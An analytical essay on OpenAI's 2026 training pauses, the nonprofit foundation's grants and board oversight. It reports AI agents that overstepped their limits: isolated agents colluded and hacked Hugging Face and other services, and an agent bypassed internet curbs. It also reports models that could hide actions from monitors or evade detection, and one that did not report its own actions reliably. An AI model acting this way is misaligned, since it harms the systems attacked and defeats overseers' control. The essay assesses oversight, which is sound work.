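In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its purpose, so the company's witnesses had a reason to show that the nonprofit still had real power. Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay (Not For Private Gain, 2026), which helped OpenAI on that point. He spoke on 12 May, so those delays cannot be among the pauses that began in July.

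Kolter also said that he had received no pushback. If another director had objected to a delay because of the grants, he would probably have counted that as pushback, so his answer is modest evidence that nobody raised the grants with him up to May.

Taylor's testimony is less reassuring. He said that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company ensured safety. He was not arguing against a delay, but a chair who thinks of the Foundation mainly as a source of grants may be quicker to see a fall in its wealth as damage to its purpose.

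OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late, so the court never ruled on whether the charity's new wealth justified the restructuring.

### The pauses

OpenAI held back several kinds of work between July and October 2026, some of them at the same time.

| What OpenAI held back | When | Reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet | From July | The break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI cleared each kind of work separately |
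| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Time to strengthen security and monitoring | Training resumed under stricter controls |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | From 7 August | Possibly critical hacking ability | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Need for more evidence that models behave as intended | OpenAI restarted the run |
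| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent got around limits on internet access | OpenAI resumed after repairs |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced on 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorisation | Reports of the decision gave no new date |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. It can involve giving the model tools and long tasks, which makes it one of the riskier stages of development.

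#### The break-in and the August pause

The July break-in began with a test of hacking skill. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models hacked four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face made it public.

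OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. Pressure against caution would be most likely to show in decisions like these. But there is no public evidence that the SSC or the board knew about them. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI did not yet understand what the activity meant, and its monitoring did not cover those tests.

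OpenAI slowed Astra for a different reason, since it says Astra had no part in the break-in. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI slowed development because its own rules required it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Those rules, set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, require safeguards during the development of such a model even if the company never plans to release it.

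On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wanted time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources towards safety.

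OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. The monitoring is ongoing, so it could eventually affect OpenAI's profits more than a two-week pause in some of its training.

OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and that some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning about its abilities. It had not announced a release date before the warning, so outsiders cannot tell how long the release was delayed.

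Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, and it could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI justified releasing it anyway by saying that it broke safety restrictions less often than the older model and that the company had added other protections. Both a careful committee and one under commercial pressure could accept that reasoning.

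#### The September pause

On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent to search for information by having it identify a blogger from clues. The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found that the system for looking up website addresses could still reach the internet, and used it to send 18 questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed this could not happen, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

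Under the August rules, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm on the most serious alerts, and were expected to pause the work if they could not. In September an automatic stop failed, and staff were unsure whether they should intervene. They stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the July attack had not been enough.

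OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training rewards already penalised what it had done. Abandoning a model costs more than pausing its training, so the decision is better evidence than the pause that OpenAI would accept a loss for safety. The size of the loss depends on how valuable the model would have been, which is not public.

The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own research systems, and the agents found ways to escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research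 reported that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was paused, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been preparing to release. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company's researchers had raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1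 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

Of the 2026 decisions, this one looks most like the kind of delay the pledges might discourage. OpenAI chose not to sell a more persistent model that customers would probably have wanted. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, so OpenAI gave up an improvement while still selling its newest main product.

### Who decided, and whether anyone mentioned the grants

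Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the SSC provides oversight. OpenAI's managers therefore probably made the decisions to pause and to restart. Jain, a company employee, explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

The SSC's part in the pauses is unclear. OpenAI's announcements of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September mention neither the committee nor the Foundation. OpenAI did say the SSC would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to Not For Private Gain. The committee may have asked for some of the pauses, approved them or only heard about them afterwards. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee can slow a model down just by asking questions, which would leave no public trace.

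OpenAI did not mention the grants or the Foundation's shares in any of its three announcements. When it described the drawbacks of the August pause, it wrote about delays to research. It publicly explained the September pause and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in terms of safety and control.

People outside OpenAI who opposed a slowdown also had arguments that did not depend on the grants. According to CBS News, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dismissed "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks said that the warnings were "becoming a panic". President Trump pointed to the economic benefits of AI, and others warned that China could pull ahead. These arguments are more familiar than one about a charity's future budget, and more people have a stake in them. Altman, who sits on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, publicly supported a slowdown.

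The Preparedness Framework may also have left directors little to decide in August, because it required OpenAI to secure Astra's development whatever the cost. It was much less specific about when work could resume. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI restarted its largest run without doing so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the rules in August. The length of a pause was therefore much more a matter of judgement than the decision to begin one, and a director worried about the share price would try to influence the length.

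### The share price and the postponed listing

Delaying a stock market listing may have cost the Foundation more than any other safety decision. In September Altman, a director of both the Foundation and OpenAI, told Fortune that listing OpenAI's shares at this stage would be "ill-advised" because the company needed more time for safety, according to Rai (2026), in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*. A listing is the easiest way for the Foundation to sell large numbers of shares, so putting it off could slow the grants more than a few weeks without training would. There is no public report that anyone objected on behalf of the Foundation's recipients.

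Altman's reason may not have been the only one. A company with disappointing sales might also prefer to wait, and safety is a more flattering explanation. But his explanation is easier to believe because he made the remark in September, before the October fall in technology shares that reporters connected with OpenAI's fundraising.

OpenAI looked for private money instead. People familiar with the funding round called it an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). The company first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage* (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026) reported that by 23 October it was seeking $1.25 trillion. The cut came three weeks after training restarted, and the new figure was still far above its $852 billion valuation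 in March.

Several things other than the pauses could explain the cut:

- Some investors thought $1.4 trillion was too much, and some were tired of funding AI companies, according to Rai, who cites the Financial Times.
- Technology shares fell that week after mixed results from Meta and Tesla, and investors worried that the industry was spending too much on infrastructure.
- Anthropic was about to list its shares, so some investors wanted to see its price before paying for OpenAI's.
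- By early November, investors also feared that the American midterm elections would make data centres harder to build, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic gives a rough check on these explanations. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's prospective investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down 13% to 20% from $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's target fell by 11%. The most likely cause of both falls is something that affects the whole industry. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion later in November, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI had problems of its own, because OpenAI's price was set in a private deal and could not recover in the same way when the market improved.

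The incidents that led to the pauses may also have put investors off. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company, an investor could worry about lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of customers. That investor would have worried just as much if OpenAI had carried on training, and the pauses may even have reassured some investors. We cannot tell from the share price alone how much of the effect came from the incidents and how much from the pauses.

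OpenAI's revenue had also stalled by the end of November, well below the company's own projections. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra could explain part of the shortfall, because a better model might have attracted customers. The September pause is a less likely cause, because it stopped training and internal work but took no product off sale. Some slowing would be normal after the previous quarter, when revenue grew by about half.

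On the earlier estimate, the pauses themselves cost the Foundation little. If the two-week and 11-day pauses had each delayed all of OpenAI's future profits, the Foundation would have lost about $1.2 billion. That figure is probably too high, because some training continued and customers kept paying. The Foundation's share of the gap between $1.4 trillion and $1.25 trillion is about $33 billion. A director who blamed the lower valuation on the pauses would have to explain why such short delays reduced it so much.

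### Not For Private Gain's September update

In September Not For Private Gain, a group that has opposed the restructuring, published the most detailed public assessment of whether OpenAI had kept its promises to the attorneys general. Two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the assessment. Much of its evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports and from sworn testimony, so its facts are better supported than its conclusions about motive.

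Its most serious charge is that OpenAI is "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The group argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the Hugging Face attack, citing the June decision to continue and an employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The evidence shows poor safety decisions, but a company can think only of its mission and still misjudge a risk. The group does not claim in the update that anyone put the grants or investors' returns ahead of safety.

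Another complaint concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it leaves out the commitment to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level. Under California's AI safety law, a company that breaks its official framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the group is right, OpenAI could abandon the rule that slowed Astra in August without risking that penalty. Whether OpenAI followed the rule would then depend on its own willingness and on the SSC.

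The update also identifies a much larger threat to the Foundation's wealth than the pauses. OpenAI has reportedly proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their shares, and it has not explained where its own 5% would come from. If it came from the Foundation, the charity would lose shares worth about $43 billion at the March valuation, more than a fifth of its stake, while the other shareholders would lose nothing. A director who objected to a two-week pause on behalf of patients but accepted this loss would be hard to believe.

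Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report on the Mission when the SSC had delayed models, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, and whether its powers would survive a stock-market listing. Christiano's appointment on 9 September has since addressed one of the group's complaints. The update also mentions a watchdog's claim that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rejected in February. California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack does not accuse directors of breaking the mission-only rule.

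### How hard a test the pauses were

The pledges did not stop OpenAI from pausing. Its managers halted work about four months after the Foundation had promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, and again while the company was looking for new investors. If concern for the grants strongly influenced the company, it would have made pausing harder at those times.

The pauses were an easy test, though. The longest, on the largest training run, lasted less than six weeks if it began when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and it was under pressure from the press and law enforcement to show that it had regained control. A company run purely for profit might have done the same to limit the damage to its reputation. In 2026 the board did not have to hold back its best model for a year, with no recent accident to justify the decision and with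 rivals still releasing theirs. The grants would put more pressure on a board in that situation.

The restarts are stronger evidence against OpenAI's caution than the pauses are. The September incident came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, and it exposed a gap that the August work had missed. OpenAI may have resumed too early because it was rushing to release models, but engineers can also overlook a badly configured server without any commercial pressure. The Foundation's grants would be one of several possible reasons for rushing, and a minor one compared with the fear of falling behind rivals or disappointing investors.

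California's lawsuit could produce better evidence, because it names the Foundation as well as the company. If the case reaches discovery, the state could ask for the minutes and messages from late August and the end of September, when OpenAI was deciding whether to restart.
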